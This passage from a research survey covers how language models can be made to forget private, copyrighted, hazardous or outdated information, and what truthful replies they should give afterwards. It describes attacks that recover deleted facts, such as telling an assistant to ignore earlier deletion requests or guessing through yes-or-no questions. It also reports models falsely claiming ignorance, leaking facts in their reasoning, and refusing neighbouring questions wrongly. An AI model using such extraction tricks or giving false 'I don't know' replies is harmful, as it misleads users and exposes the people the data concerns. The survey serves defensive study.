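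Cooper and colleagues question how much unlearning can do about hazardous knowledge, because most of that knowledge has legitimate uses. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a school chemistry course, but removing school chemistry would be absurd. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the person already knows. A user who has most of a recipe might need only an explanation of one ordinary reaction, and no reply policy can distinguish that user from a student who asks the same question.

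The possible replies affect them quite differently, though:

| Reply | Someone planning an attack | A student with a legitimate question |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answer | May lose time, or cause an accident | May believe it and get hurt |
| Refusal with a reason | Learns that the topic is restricted and may try other wordings | Learns where the limit is and can ask a teacher |
| "I don't know" | May look elsewhere | May look elsewhere, without learning that there is a limit |

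The wrong answer is unreliable even against the attacker, who can check it against other sources or ask the model again.

For hazardous knowledge, a refusal is better than "I don't know" because users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. Suppose a developer has removed a dangerous laboratory method from a model, and a user pastes in a document that describes it and asks for help with a difficult step. The model can now reason about the method from the prompt, and Cooper and colleagues warn that its output may be the same as if nothing had been unlearned. "I don't know" would make little sense with the description in the prompt, but the model could still truthfully say "I won't help with this procedure." WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't test whether it does.

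The model has to refuse a whole category of detail rather than single facts, because if it discusses four techniques and refuses to discuss a fifth, an attacker learns which one matters. It should still explain how infections spread, how to treat them and how to work safely in a laboratory, because people need those answers. A web post, *critique of machine unlearning*, suggests that leading AI companies rely on refusal training and safe completions because these methods train the model towards a definite reply, which is easier to learn.

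Ren and colleagues think that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. That is plausible when the developer runs the model and can add filters, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out. Removal is harder to undo, but it doesn't guarantee safety either. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, unrelated text brought back answers to unsafe questions about biohazards. A developer who publishes a model's parameters therefore can't rely on a refusal alone.

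### Outdated facts

When medical guidance has been superseded, the model should give the updated fact, preferably with a date, because the danger is that it presents the old advice as current. The old advice doesn't have to be kept secret.

After its medical advice is corrected, a model should still be able to say what doctors used to recommend. A patient who had the old treatment ten years ago may want to know what it was, and a historian of medicine may want to know why the advice changed. Erasing the old advice entirely would prevent these answers, so a good correction changes only the model's answer about current treatment.

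Good test results are usually enough when a developer corrects a model, as Liu argues, but not always when the facts are about people. The GDPR's accuracy principle applies to such facts, and Cooper and colleagues note that Virginia's consumer privacy law includes requirements to correct data. They suggest a developer could comply by retraining the model on the corrected data instead of the wrong data.

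Sometimes outdated information has no replacement yet. If a regulator withdraws a drug and doctors haven't agreed on an alternative, the model should say that the earlier advice no longer applies and refer the patient to a doctor. A bare refusal or "I don't know" would leave out the warning.

### Facts a user asks an assistant to delete

Many assistants now save facts from conversations in a memory, a store of text outside the model, and look them up in later sessions. If Marta Ellingham tells an assistant where she lives and later asks it to forget this, the developer can delete the saved record without changing the model's parameters. The statement "I have nothing saved about your address" could then be exactly true. However, Xu and colleagues point out that the fact may survive in summaries, search indexes and caches.

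In October 2026, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, published a benchmark for such requests, called BEMULA. It has 50 long artificial conversations spread over many sessions, with 135 requests of six types:

- Factual requests cover a single fact, such as a medical check-up in December 2024.
- Compositional requests combine several facts, such as a study plan and a favourite cycling route.
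- Semantic requests cover a whole category, such as everything about the user's finances.
- Inferential requests concern a conclusion that the user never stated. For example, an assistant can work out how long someone has lived in her home from where she lives and when she moved in.
- Temporal requests cover everything from a certain period.
- Replacement requests give a new value for an old one, such as a changed taste in restaurants.

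Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the deletion requests. This lets Xie and colleagues distinguish a system that forgot a fact from one that never saved it. They ask 1,742 questions in five groups. Retention questions check whether the system saved the fact in the control version, and efficacy questions check whether it forgot the fact after the request. Preservation questions ask about facts the user didn't want deleted. Relearning questions test whether the system can save a new fact of the same kind. Attack questions try to recover the deleted fact in five ways, such as guessing it in a yes-or-no question or telling the assistant to ignore earlier deletion requests.

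BEMULA specifies how a system should respond after unlearning. The system gets credit for forgetting only if it says the information is unavailable and doesn't reveal it. For a replacement request, it must give the new value. An invented answer or nonsense would fail, although some other unlearning scores accept any reply that omits the old answer.

The table shows some of the results, in percent. "Whole conversation" means the model reads the full transcript each time and has no separate memory. LangMem and Mem0 are memory systems.

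| System and model | Saved | Forgotten | Other facts kept | Attacks resisted | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Whole conversation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
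| Mem0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 12.6 | 0.0 |

The best pass rate was 1.5%, or two requests out of 135. To pass a request, a system must correctly answer every question about it and three about other facts, which makes about 15 questions on average. This strict standard lowers the pass rate, but it isn't the main problem. A system that got each question right 90% of the time, independently, would still pass about 21% of requests, and no system came near 90% on the efficacy or attack questions.

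An attack counts as resisted only if it recovers the fact in the control version and fails after the request, so an attack that fails in both versions does not raise the system's attack score. Xie and colleagues interpret LangMem's 35.7% as a leak in roughly two thirds of attacks, but some of those attacks may have failed in both versions.

Most of the memory systems had no good way to act on a request to forget something. A simple retrieval system saved the request like any other message, and since people often name the fact they want deleted, this could leave an extra copy of it. LangMem could delete notes, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. Xie and colleagues chose to test only requests made in conversation, so their results don't show what happens when a user deletes a memory by hand.

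The "whole conversation" rows show how "I don't have that information" can be false, since the model had the entire transcript and was only following an instruction to act as if it had forgotten. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also gave this blanket reply in 66 of its 81 failures on facts it should have kept. A user who asked the assistant to forget her bank might hear that it doesn't know her work schedule either, and wrongly conclude that it had deleted the schedule too.

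Systems did much better on replacement requests. On GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. No system scored above 30.5% on the attack questions for these requests, and the old values often remained in memory. An old restaurant preference left in memory hardly matters, but it could be dangerous if the user has moved to get away from someone and the old value still shows where her family lives.

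### The replies each application allows

The table applies the five questions to the typical version of each application and gives the replies that follow from them.

| | Private data | Copyrighted text | Hazardous knowledge | Outdated facts | Deleted memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep from whom? | Strangers, including those with the parameters | Anyone who would receive a copy | Anyone who might misuse it | Nobody | Anyone using the assistant, and its operator |
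| Harm from a wrong reply | To her or to a third party | Low for fiction, higher for claims about the book | Accidents | Injury | Decisions based on a false record |
| Visible removal? | Only for the whole category | Yes | Only for the whole category | Yes | To the user, not to others |
| Still answer | Her public role | Facts, summary, criticism | Medicine, safety, ordinary science | The history of the advice | All other memories |
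| True replacement? | None she would accept | A summary | Safe general information | Usually | Only if the user gives one |
| **Preferred** | Category refusal | Refusal citing copyright, with a summary | Category refusal with safe help | Updated fact | "I have nothing saved about that" |
| **Allowed** | "I don't know", if true and usual | Clearly labelled new scene | "I don't know", if true; nonsense as a last resort | Notice that the old advice no longer applies | Removal notice, if the user wants one |
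| **Excluded** | Invented fact, personal notice, nonsense | Close copy, invented plot given as real, nonsense | Invented procedure | Old advice as current, invented advice, bare refusal, nonsense | Invented fact, refusal, nonsense |

The table allows nonsense only for hazardous questions, where the attacker should get no useful information anyway. In the other columns, nonsense would either reveal which item was removed or replace a reply that the user could have understood.

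Memory deletion is the only application in which the assistant should not respond with a refusal. The facts belong to the user asking, and "I won't tell you your address" suggests that the assistant has kept what she asked it to delete. "I have nothing saved about that" tells her what she wants to know, provided it is true. A notice such as "You asked me to delete your address in May" is more informative, but it requires the assistant to keep a record of the deletion. Someone else with access to her account could also read the notice, so she should be able to choose whether to see such notices.

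"I don't know" is never the first choice for facts stored in a model's parameters, mainly because developers can rarely be sure that it is true. This answer would be a stronger option for private data and hazardous knowledge if developers could reliably test whether the information had been removed.

### One model for a hospital and the public

These entries are based on a single audience, but a developer may have several. Suppose a hospital and a public website use the same model. The hospital's infection specialists need detailed answers about a dangerous virus, including some that the model should refuse to give the website's visitors. The model can't contain this knowledge for the specialists and lack it for everyone else.

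One option is to keep the knowledge in the model and withhold it from the public. The model must then refuse public requests, because "I don't know" would be false. This option also depends on the model recognising who is asking and keeping to the rule. Takashiro and colleagues achieved a rate of about 95% at best, at which the model could still reveal the knowledge in response to up to 50 of every 1,000 public questions.

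A better option is to remove the detailed knowledge from the shared model and keep it in documents that only identified hospital staff can search. The hospital's system adds the relevant pages to the prompt, and the model reasons from them. Cooper and colleagues describe it as a weakness of unlearning that a prompt can restore what the developer removed, but this design relies on that effect. The public website has no access to the documents, so a mistake there can't reveal their contents.

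The drawback is that unlearning may also have damaged the model's knowledge of related biology, which it needs to understand the documents. Staff logins can also be stolen. If the answers the hospital gets are too poor, it needs a separate model with its own access controls, which costs more but means that one set of parameters doesn't have to serve both groups.

### One fact with two reasons for removal

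Suppose Marta Ellingham has moved, but the model still says that she lives at 12 Quarry Lane. The company that supplied the data sends the developer a correction with her new address. She separately asks the developer to stop the model from revealing where she lives. The model would have to give her new address to satisfy the company's correction, but give no address at all to satisfy her privacy request.

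The developer should first rule out every reply excluded by any reason that applies, then use the preferences to rank the rest. Privacy excludes the new address, so the developer should use the category refusal. The correction is still useful, because the old address would also be wrong if the model ever leaked it or if the person later agreed to be listed.

The developer should therefore record both reasons. If she withdraws her privacy request, the model may answer again, but it must not give the outdated address. Xu and colleagues' description of a removal request includes a policy for this. The policy covers how long information may be kept, how it may be used later, and who may authorise its return.

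Sometimes the requirements of two applications together rule out every reply to a question. For example, a model's advice on treating exposure to a poison may be outdated and need correction, while its knowledge of how to make the poison is hazardous. If someone asks about the poison in general, a refusal withholds treatment advice from a patient who needs it, and a full answer may help an attacker. The developer has to divide the subject and specify a reply for each part, so that the model gives the current treatment to anyone who asks and refuses to explain the synthesis.

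### Who sets the target

Xu and colleagues distinguish the person who requests a removal, the party that authorises it and the operator that carries it out. One party may have several of these roles. With hazardous knowledge, the developer often has all three, so nobody else checks its decision about how much biology to withhold. A student who gets a vague "I don't know" may never find out that somebody made that decision. If the model instead refuses and names the category, the student can at least object.

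In a privacy case, the requester should be able to veto replies that expose her. Marta Ellingham can reasonably insist that the model not mention her request. But she shouldn't be able to demand that it give a false address, because that would harm the household at 8 Mill Road and the people who ask. A request alone also shouldn't be enough to get information removed. A politician might ask to remove a true report about his conduct in office, and the public-interest exceptions to Article 17 exist partly for such cases.

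Courts and regulators set the minimum that developers must do. Cooper and colleagues advise them not to expect perfect results, and to ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to remove the data and suppress related outputs. If they follow this advice, a developer could meet its legal duty while some of the information remains in the model. In that case, the model shouldn't tell users that the information is gone.

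Within these limits, the company that deploys the model is often best placed to choose the wording, because it knows who is asking. A hospital can have the model direct a patient to a ward, and a library can have it direct a reader to the novel. The developer of an open model may never learn where people use it, and so has to train a reply that makes sense without such details.

Users have a weaker claim to the missing information than the person it concerns, but they still have an interest in not being misled. Their preferences can affect how much the model explains and which alternatives it offers. If a user asked the assistant to delete a memory, she should decide whether it later reminds her that she deleted something.

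## How a target response can be specified and trained

Once everyone with a say has agreed on a reply, the developer has to describe it precisely enough to train a model on it and test the result. An instruction like "Remove Marta Ellingham's address" is too vague to train on or test against.

### Scope and response

An unlearning target should specify both a scope and a response, as Liao and colleagues require. They define the scope of a forget example as every text equivalent to it. Two texts are equivalent for a given task if they represent the same unit of knowledge, so a Spanish question about the address is in the scope of the English one.

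The definition is hard to apply because equivalence is transitive. If "12 Quarry Lane" is the same knowledge as "Quarry Lane", and "Quarry Lane" is the same knowledge as "the north side of Westbrook", then "12 Quarry Lane" is also the same knowledge as "the north side of Westbrook". Someone has to decide where to draw the line, and examples on both sides record that decision better than a formula. The short specification below covers the address and assumes that Marta Ellingham chairs the local council.

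| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Inside the scope | "Where does Marta Ellingham live?"; the same question in any language; "Complete this: Marta Ellingham's home address is"; "Is it 12 Quarry Lane?"; the same questions about any other private address |
| Outside the scope | "What has Marta Ellingham said about the new bus route?"; "How can I write to the council?"; "How do I get to Quarry Lane?"; "What is the address of Westbrook library?" |
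| Preferred reply | "I don't give out people's home addresses", with a public way to reach the person if there is one |
| Allowed replies | The same statement in other words or in the user's language; "I don't know", if it is true and the usual reply for home addresses |
| Excluded replies | Any home address, real or invented; part of one; a yes or no to a guess; a notice about her alone; nonsense |
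| Intermediate text | The same exclusions, for any reasoning the model writes before its reply |

The ban on answering guesses has to cover wrong guesses as well. If the model said "no" to 8 Mill Road and refused to comment on 12 Quarry Lane, a user could find the house by guessing addresses until the model refused to comment.

The questions outside the scope matter as much as those inside it. When Liao and colleagues deliberately widened the scope on the TOFU benchmark from an author's profile to personal information in general, the model wrongly refused questions that only hinted at personal information. With a scope that wide, a model might refuse to discuss the council's bus route because the question names a person.

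Some borderline cases need a separate decision. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from Marta Ellingham with her address at the top and asks the model to lay out an envelope for the reply. Refusing wouldn't protect anyone, since the user already has the address, but a model trained only on the first row of the table might well refuse.

### Preferring a refusal to the old answer

The most direct way to train a reply is rejection tuning, which fine-tunes the model to answer the forget questions with a refusal. It has little effect under the strict test in *Unlearning That Lasts*, which counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of several rewordings, both with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. In the paper's experiment on ten famous people from RWKU, a small Phi-3 model could still answer 74.8% of the questions after rejection tuning, down from 78.6%.

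Direct preference optimization (DPO) also pushes down the old answer, with the refusal as the preferred reply and the old answer as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{refusal}}-\Delta_{\text{old}})\big)\big]$$

This loss is nearly the same as AltPO's, but with a refusal in place of the invented answer. Each $\Delta$ is again the change in a reply's log-probability since training began.

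DPO specifies a reply, but its loss depends only on how much more that reply's log-probability has risen than the old answer's. Suppose the old answer, an address, starts with a probability of 0.90 and the refusal with about one in ten billion, a log-probability of −23. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69. If the refusal's log-probability rises by 20 and the address's stays the same, the loss falls to 0.13. The refusal now has a probability of about 0.05, and the model still gives the address nine times out of ten.

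The loss also falls to 0.13 if the old answer's log-probability drops by 20 and the refusal's doesn't change. The model then gives neither reply, and what it says instead is as unspecified as it is after NPO. Longer training can fix either problem, but a low loss doesn't prove that it has, so the developer has to check the probability of each reply separately.

### Reasoning about the scope

DPO and rejection tuning show the model what to say to the listed questions, and leave it to generalise from there. Targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), the method that Liao and colleagues propose, also trains the model to work out whether a question belongs to the scope. For every forget example $x$, they have another model, DeepSeek-reasoner, write a reasoning trace $r$ that explains why the example is covered, followed by a refusal $s$ that fits it. The first loss is ordinary training on both parts:

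$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log P(r_i\mid x_i;\theta) + \log P(s_i\mid r_i,x_i;\theta)\big]$$

The second loss, weighted by $\alpha$, is gradient ascent on the forget examples plus ordinary training on the retain set. It is added because learning a new way to respond doesn't erase the information already stored in the parameters.

DeepSeek-reasoner graded the replies from 0 to 10. On the biology part of WMDP, TRU's replies to forget questions averaged 7.01 across relevance, refusal and helpfulness. The next best method, which trains on refusals without reasoning, averaged 2.26. Translating the questions into Spanish lowered TRU's score by only 0.24, and into Russian by 0.47.

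Leaving out parts of the method shows what each one does:

| Version | Replies to forget questions | Replies to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRU | 7.01 | 4.19 |
| Without reasoning traces | 8.99 | 2.87 |
| Without the gradient-ascent loss | 5.50 | 2.92 |
| Without the target loss | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the traces, the model scores better on refusal and worse on everything else, which suggests that it refuses questions it should answer. The traces seem to help it tell which questions to refuse.

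These grades should be read with some caution, because the model that graded the results also wrote the training targets and may favour its own style of refusal. The grades for other questions are also odd. The original model averaged 4.21 and RMU 6.48, which would mean that unlearning made the model much better at questions it was not supposed to affect. TRU's average barely changed, at 4.19, because it combines a rise in readability with a fall in specificity from 3.45 to 2.56.

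A rival group, Ju and colleagues, got much worse results with TRU. On the same Zephyr model, it lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from 57.7% to 28.0%, close to guessing. But in the same study RMU lowered accuracy to 23.0%, whereas Gu and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge after RMU on that model. Ju and colleagues may have used poor settings for the competing methods, so how much TRU harms general knowledge is still uncertain.

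### Redirecting activations toward inability

A developer can also train the model to enter the internal state in which it normally says it can't answer, without writing a target reply. LUNAR redirects activations toward this state for questions about the forgotten material, and ReVa does something similar after RMU has disrupted the knowledge. The model then generates its own reply, which can fit the question better than a stock phrase.

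The danger is that the model says it can't answer while the knowledge stays intact. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen and colleagues include a simple version of redirection as a control. They gave an image-and-text model 32 questions twice, once instructing it to answer accurately and once to say "I don't know", and averaged the difference in its activations. They then ran the model, otherwise unchanged, with the average difference added to its last layer.

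With the redirection, the model answered exactly "I don't know" to 92.50% of the forget questions and got none of them right. But when it had to pick one of four letters, it was right 45.83% of the time, compared with 64.17% without the redirection and 25% by guessing. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" had much the same effect, producing that answer to 100% of the questions and 43.33% accuracy on the multiple-choice test. LUNAR may do better because it trains the parameters, which this control doesn't, but a developer who uses it would still need the multiple-choice test to find out.

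### Keeping the change away from other knowledge

Specifying the reply doesn't determine how training changes the model's other answers. Ju and colleagues try to control that with a geometric constraint.

Before training starts, another language model writes each target response in two parts, a reason for refusing and then the reply. For a question about the profession of an invented author's father, the reason is that the question asks for private family information that the model should not disclose. The reply is a refusal that suggests literary themes or cultural topics instead.

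The constraint concerns where the model may change. A layer multiplies its input $h$, a list of numbers, by a matrix $W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save computation, leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$. Ju and colleagues insert a projection before them:

$$W'h = Wh + s\,B A P^{\perp} h$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and $P^{\perp}$ removes from $h$ the directions typical of retained text. The method finds these by running the original model on the retain set and keeping enough of the strongest directions to account for 90% of the measured signal.

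For example, suppose a layer's input has two numbers, and the first is the protected direction. A retained question produces the input (3.0, 0.1), and a forgotten one produces (2.0, 1.5). The projection sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 0.1) and (0, 1.5), so the same trained matrices change the layer's output fifteen times as much for the forgotten question as for the retained one. The constraint doesn't protect a retained question that has a large component outside the protected directions.

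Training raises the probability of the target reply, lowers the probability of the old answer and preserves the retained answers. The table gives the main results for removing 5% of TOFU. "Extractable" measures how much of the old answer the model can still complete. The next two columns measure word overlap, first with the right answers on the retain set and then with the target replies.

| Version | Extractable | Retained answers | Target replies |
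|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Full method | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Without lowering the old answer | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Without the projection | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Without the retain loss | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The version that never lowers the probability of the old answer imitates the target reply best but has forgotten almost nothing, so a test of the replies alone would rank this version first. The projection helps protect the other answers, but the ordinary retain loss protects them far more.

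The two forget losses also compete. As Ju and colleagues gave more weight to suppressing the old answer, the output's overlap with the target reply dropped from 0.77 to 0.45. The full method lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 27.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.5%.

### Separate channels for forgetting and replying

The clearest attempt to train both the loss of an answer and a truthful reply is Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), the method that Chen and colleagues propose. They aim for what they call honest ignorance, with three conditions:

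- When the model has to choose among options and can't refuse, its ranking of the right answer should give nothing away. It should not consistently rank that answer first, and it should not push it into last place either, because someone who knew this could pick the least likely option.
- The model should decline questions about forgotten content instead of inventing answers, and go on answering retained questions.
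- Its performance on everything else should stay about the same.

To meet these aims, FASD uses three channels that train at once. The knowledge channel lowers the probability of the old answer with NPO's loss, but only on the tokens that carry the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", the loss applies only to "Jasper Norwood".

The behaviour channel teaches the reply, using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher:

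1. The model in training answers a forget question eight times in its own words.
2. The teacher gets the same question with an instruction that it has no information about this person and should say only that it doesn't know.
3. At each token of the eight replies, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the model's own probabilities toward the teacher's.

Because the model trains on replies it generated itself, it also learns how to continue after starting a wrong reply. This causes a problem in the third step, because the teacher can still produce the answer and has only been instructed to deny it. If the model in training has written "The person's name is Jasper", the teacher tends to continue with "Norwood", and training would teach the model the forgotten name again.

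Chen and colleagues therefore mask the answer. They set the probability of the blocked tokens to zero and rescale the others:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathbb{1}[v\notin B]}{\sum_{u\notin B}p(u)}$$

where $B$ is the set of blocked tokens. Suppose that after "Marta Ellingham lives at", the teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.30, "an" 0.50 and "home" 0.20. With "12" blocked, "an" rises to 0.71 and "home" to 0.29. The first token of the answer is always in the blocked set for that question, and later tokens join it only once the text before them matches the answer. "Quarry" is thus off limits after "12" but not elsewhere.

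The retain channel works like the behaviour channel with the opposite instruction. The teacher receives the right answer to a retained question, and the model learns to reply as the teacher does. Training uses four retained questions for every forgotten one.

### What FASD removes, and what it leaves

Chen and colleagues tested FASD on 500 invented people with photographs and biographies. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy when the model could decline to answer, before and after unlearning 5% of the people. The held-out test covers the same people with reworded questions and altered images.

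| Model | Forget set | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.17% → 1.67% | 49.17% → 7.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.67% → 5.00% | 60.83% → 40.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.67% → 19.17% | 41.67% → 35.83% |

On two of the three models, most of the forgetting doesn't carry over to the held-out test. Even with the option to decline, the 8B model still answers 40% of the questions correctly, well above the rate of guessing. The altered images may be the main reason, since accuracy stayed at 3.89% when Chen and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions but kept the original photographs. If the images are the reason, the model has partly learned to withhold information about particular pictures, and cropping a photograph could bring some of it back.

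Forgetting also weakens as the share of people to be forgotten grows. The 8B model's accuracy on the forget set fell by 56.67 points when that share was 5%, 46.12 points at 10% and 38.11 points at 15%.

The next table shows results for the 8B model with individual parts removed. "Forced" is accuracy when the model must choose a letter. An automatic judge rated the refusals from 0 to 5.

| Version | Free to decline | Forced | Quality of refusals | Retained questions refused |
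|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.67% | 64.17% | not rated | not given |
| Full FASD | 5.00% | 15.83% | 4.42 | 1.16% |
| No knowledge channel | 42.50% | 50.00% | 4.10 | 0.53% |
| No behaviour channel | 53.33% | 58.33% | 1.09 | 0.00% |
| No masking | 16.67% | 21.67% | 4.50 | 0.42% |
| No retain channel | 3.33% | 8.33% | 5.00 | 100.00% |

The knowledge channel alone lowers forced-choice accuracy by only 6 points and the behaviour channel alone by 14, but together they lower it by 48. This doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' description of the channels as separate, one for forgetting and one for replying. Learning to decline evidently contributes to the loss of the answer, or at least to the model's failure to choose it, and the researchers don't explain why.

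### Scores below chance

Full FASD's forced-choice accuracy is 15.83%, below the 25% that guessing would give. This seems to breach the first condition, because a model that picks the right answer less often than guessing would must have some way of distinguishing it from the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues reply by checking where the model ranks the right answer among the four options. It ranked first on 15.83% of the questions, second on 30.00%, third on 30.00% and last on 24.17%. Because the right answer isn't unusually common in last place, an attacker gains nothing by picking the least likely option. An attacker who ruled out the model's first choice and guessed among the other three would be right about 28% of the time.

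A score of 15.83% on 120 questions is 19 right answers, while guessing would average 30. Guessing would score that low only about 1% of the time, so the shortfall is probably not luck. When Chen and colleagues rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter, accuracy rose to 27.71%. The model apparently picks certain letters more often, and the original order happened to put the right answers under others.

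The result is compatible with the first condition, with two reservations. First, the model is wrong with some confidence. In the original order, its most likely wrong letter was typically about 40 times as likely as the right one. The condition allows this, though a model without the knowledge ought to be unsure. Second, the ranking checks cover only the forget set, so they can't explain away the 40% on the held-out test, where the model clearly still favours the right answers.

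The refusals on the forget set seem to be mostly true. The 8B model said exactly "I don't know" to 70% of the questions. When it had to choose a letter for those questions, it was right on 17%, no better than guessing.

### How far a refusal spreads

JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, takes a simpler approach to the reply. It trains toward a fixed phrase, "No idea", with a loss that starts gently. For a target token with probability $q$, the size of the training signal under the usual loss and under JensUn's is

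$$2(1-q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At the start of training, the model almost never says "No idea". When the probability of that reply is $q = 0.001$, the usual loss gives a training signal of 2.0 and JensUn's gives 0.007. The strong early signal from the usual loss does lasting damage to the model's other answers. An automatic judge compared each trained model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, where a score of 0.50 would mean they were equally good. The model trained with JensUn scored 0.48, and the one trained with the usual loss scored 0.36.

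The alternative target, "Don't know that", worked as well for forgetting but scored slightly lower on general replies, at 0.44. Because this compares only two short statements of ignorance, it doesn't show that a refusal with a reason, such as the one specified for the address, would train as easily.

JensUn also trains a slightly different target from the phrase it specifies. It repeats the phrase and cuts it off to match the length of the old answer, so a long answer becomes "No idea No idea No idea No". This teaches the model to repeat itself, which may be one reason why *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* found so much gibberish in JensUn's replies.

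After unlearning with JensUn, the model wrongly refused 4.2% of the time on neighbouring questions and 9.0% of the time near the Cod Wars, but these refusals came from a minority of questions. It refused none of the ten wordings for 88.2% of the retained questions, and only about three or four on average for the rest.

Even if a model refuses only a few per cent of questions about neighbouring topics, its wrong refusals can outnumber its right ones, because people ask about those topics far more often than about the forgotten one. Suppose that 10 questions concern the forgotten topic and 1,000 concern its neighbours. If the model refuses 4.2% of the neighbouring questions, it makes 42 wrong refusals and at most 10 right ones.

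Refusal rates also don't count questions that a model answers wrongly without refusing. On RWKU, JensUn cut accuracy on neighbouring questions from 60.8% to 42.4%. A specification should therefore set separate limits on refusals and lost accuracy for questions outside the scope.

### Text that the model writes before its reply

A reasoning model may state the forgotten facts in the steps it writes before answering, then give an evasive final answer. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes this problem on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces.

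They compared several methods on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table converts their results for 5% of the authors into shares of all replies to forget questions. "Refusal training" used reasoning traces that end in "I don't know", and R²MU extends RMU to reasoning traces.

| Method | Leaks the answer | Makes something up | Coherent "I don't know" | Breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
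| Gradient ascent | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Refusal training | 68.0% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| R²MU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| REDaCT | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Refusal training produced the target response only 4% of the time. The rate was about 50% on the smallest forget set, so a specification that works for two authors may fail for ten. The model trained with R²MU leaked nothing because its reasoning turned into repeated tokens and never reached an answer.

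REDaCT leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence for forgotten content. At the first leak, the system deletes the rest of the trace, inserts a trained vector that steers the model toward "I don't know", and has the model continue from there. The method scored 0.98 out of 1 for keeping forgotten content out of the traces. It added 5.9% to the response time for questions about forgotten content and 0.8% for others. It also worked on indirect questions that combined several facts, where at least 93% of the non-leaking replies were coherent refusals.

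The resulting "I don't know" is false, since the model still has the facts. In the largest test, the classifier found a leak in the first draft of all 400 traces, so the system writes the forgotten content each time and then discards it. A developer who uses it must keep those drafts out of logs and can't show users the reasoning until the check is over. Nothing in the method seems to prevent steering the model toward the truthful "I can't discuss this author" instead.

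TRU has a related risk. Liao and colleagues describe its targets as containing the underlying knowledge to be removed, because the trace has to explain why a question is in scope. For the address, "this asks where a private person lives" is enough. A trace containing "this asks about 12 Quarry Lane" would teach the model the address it should forget.

### What a specification still leaves open

When two requests give different targets for the same question, training on both doesn't resolve the conflict. In ordinary training, the model learns to reproduce the mix of replies in its data, so with equal numbers of examples it would give each reply about half the time. If one request asks the model to withhold a person's address and another asks it to correct that address, the model would refuse some users and give others the new address. The developer has to decide which request takes priority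 before training starts. The developer also has to recheck old retain sets when a new request arrives, because an earlier job may have trained the model to keep the information that the new request covers.

Several replies may also be equally acceptable. FASD handles this better than training on a fixed phrase, because its loss penalises a model for dropping any reply to which the teacher model gives a high probability. The trained model should therefore keep a range of refusals, but a range is harder to test. Ju and colleagues measure overlap with one written target per question, so their score of 0.48 could mean that half the replies were bad, or that most were good but worded differently from the target. A specification that lists claims instead of sentences, like the one for the address, needs a judge that can distinguish "I don't give out home addresses" from "I don't know her address".

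Different deployments may need different replies from the same model. Methods that train a LoRA adapter make this practical, because a developer can attach one adapter for a hospital and another for a public website. But the adapter only suppresses the old knowledge. Switching it off restores all of that knowledge, and FASD uses the model in that state as its teacher. To remove Marta Ellingham's address from a published model, the developer has to merge the adapter into the parameters and withhold the original version.

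A reply policy may not belong in the model's parameters, since the instructions, filters and interface around the model are easier to change. A hospital can use them to reword a refusal in an afternoon, add a telephone number, or state the legal reason, without another training run that might damage other answers. They can also apply different rules to different users.

Like any filter, it also needs some record of the removed content, and people who run the model themselves can leave it out. An open model therefore needs to have the refusal in its parameters. For a hosted model, it makes more sense to train a plain refusal for the whole category and leave the details to the system, so that if the filter fails, the user sees the plain refusal rather than, for example, an address.
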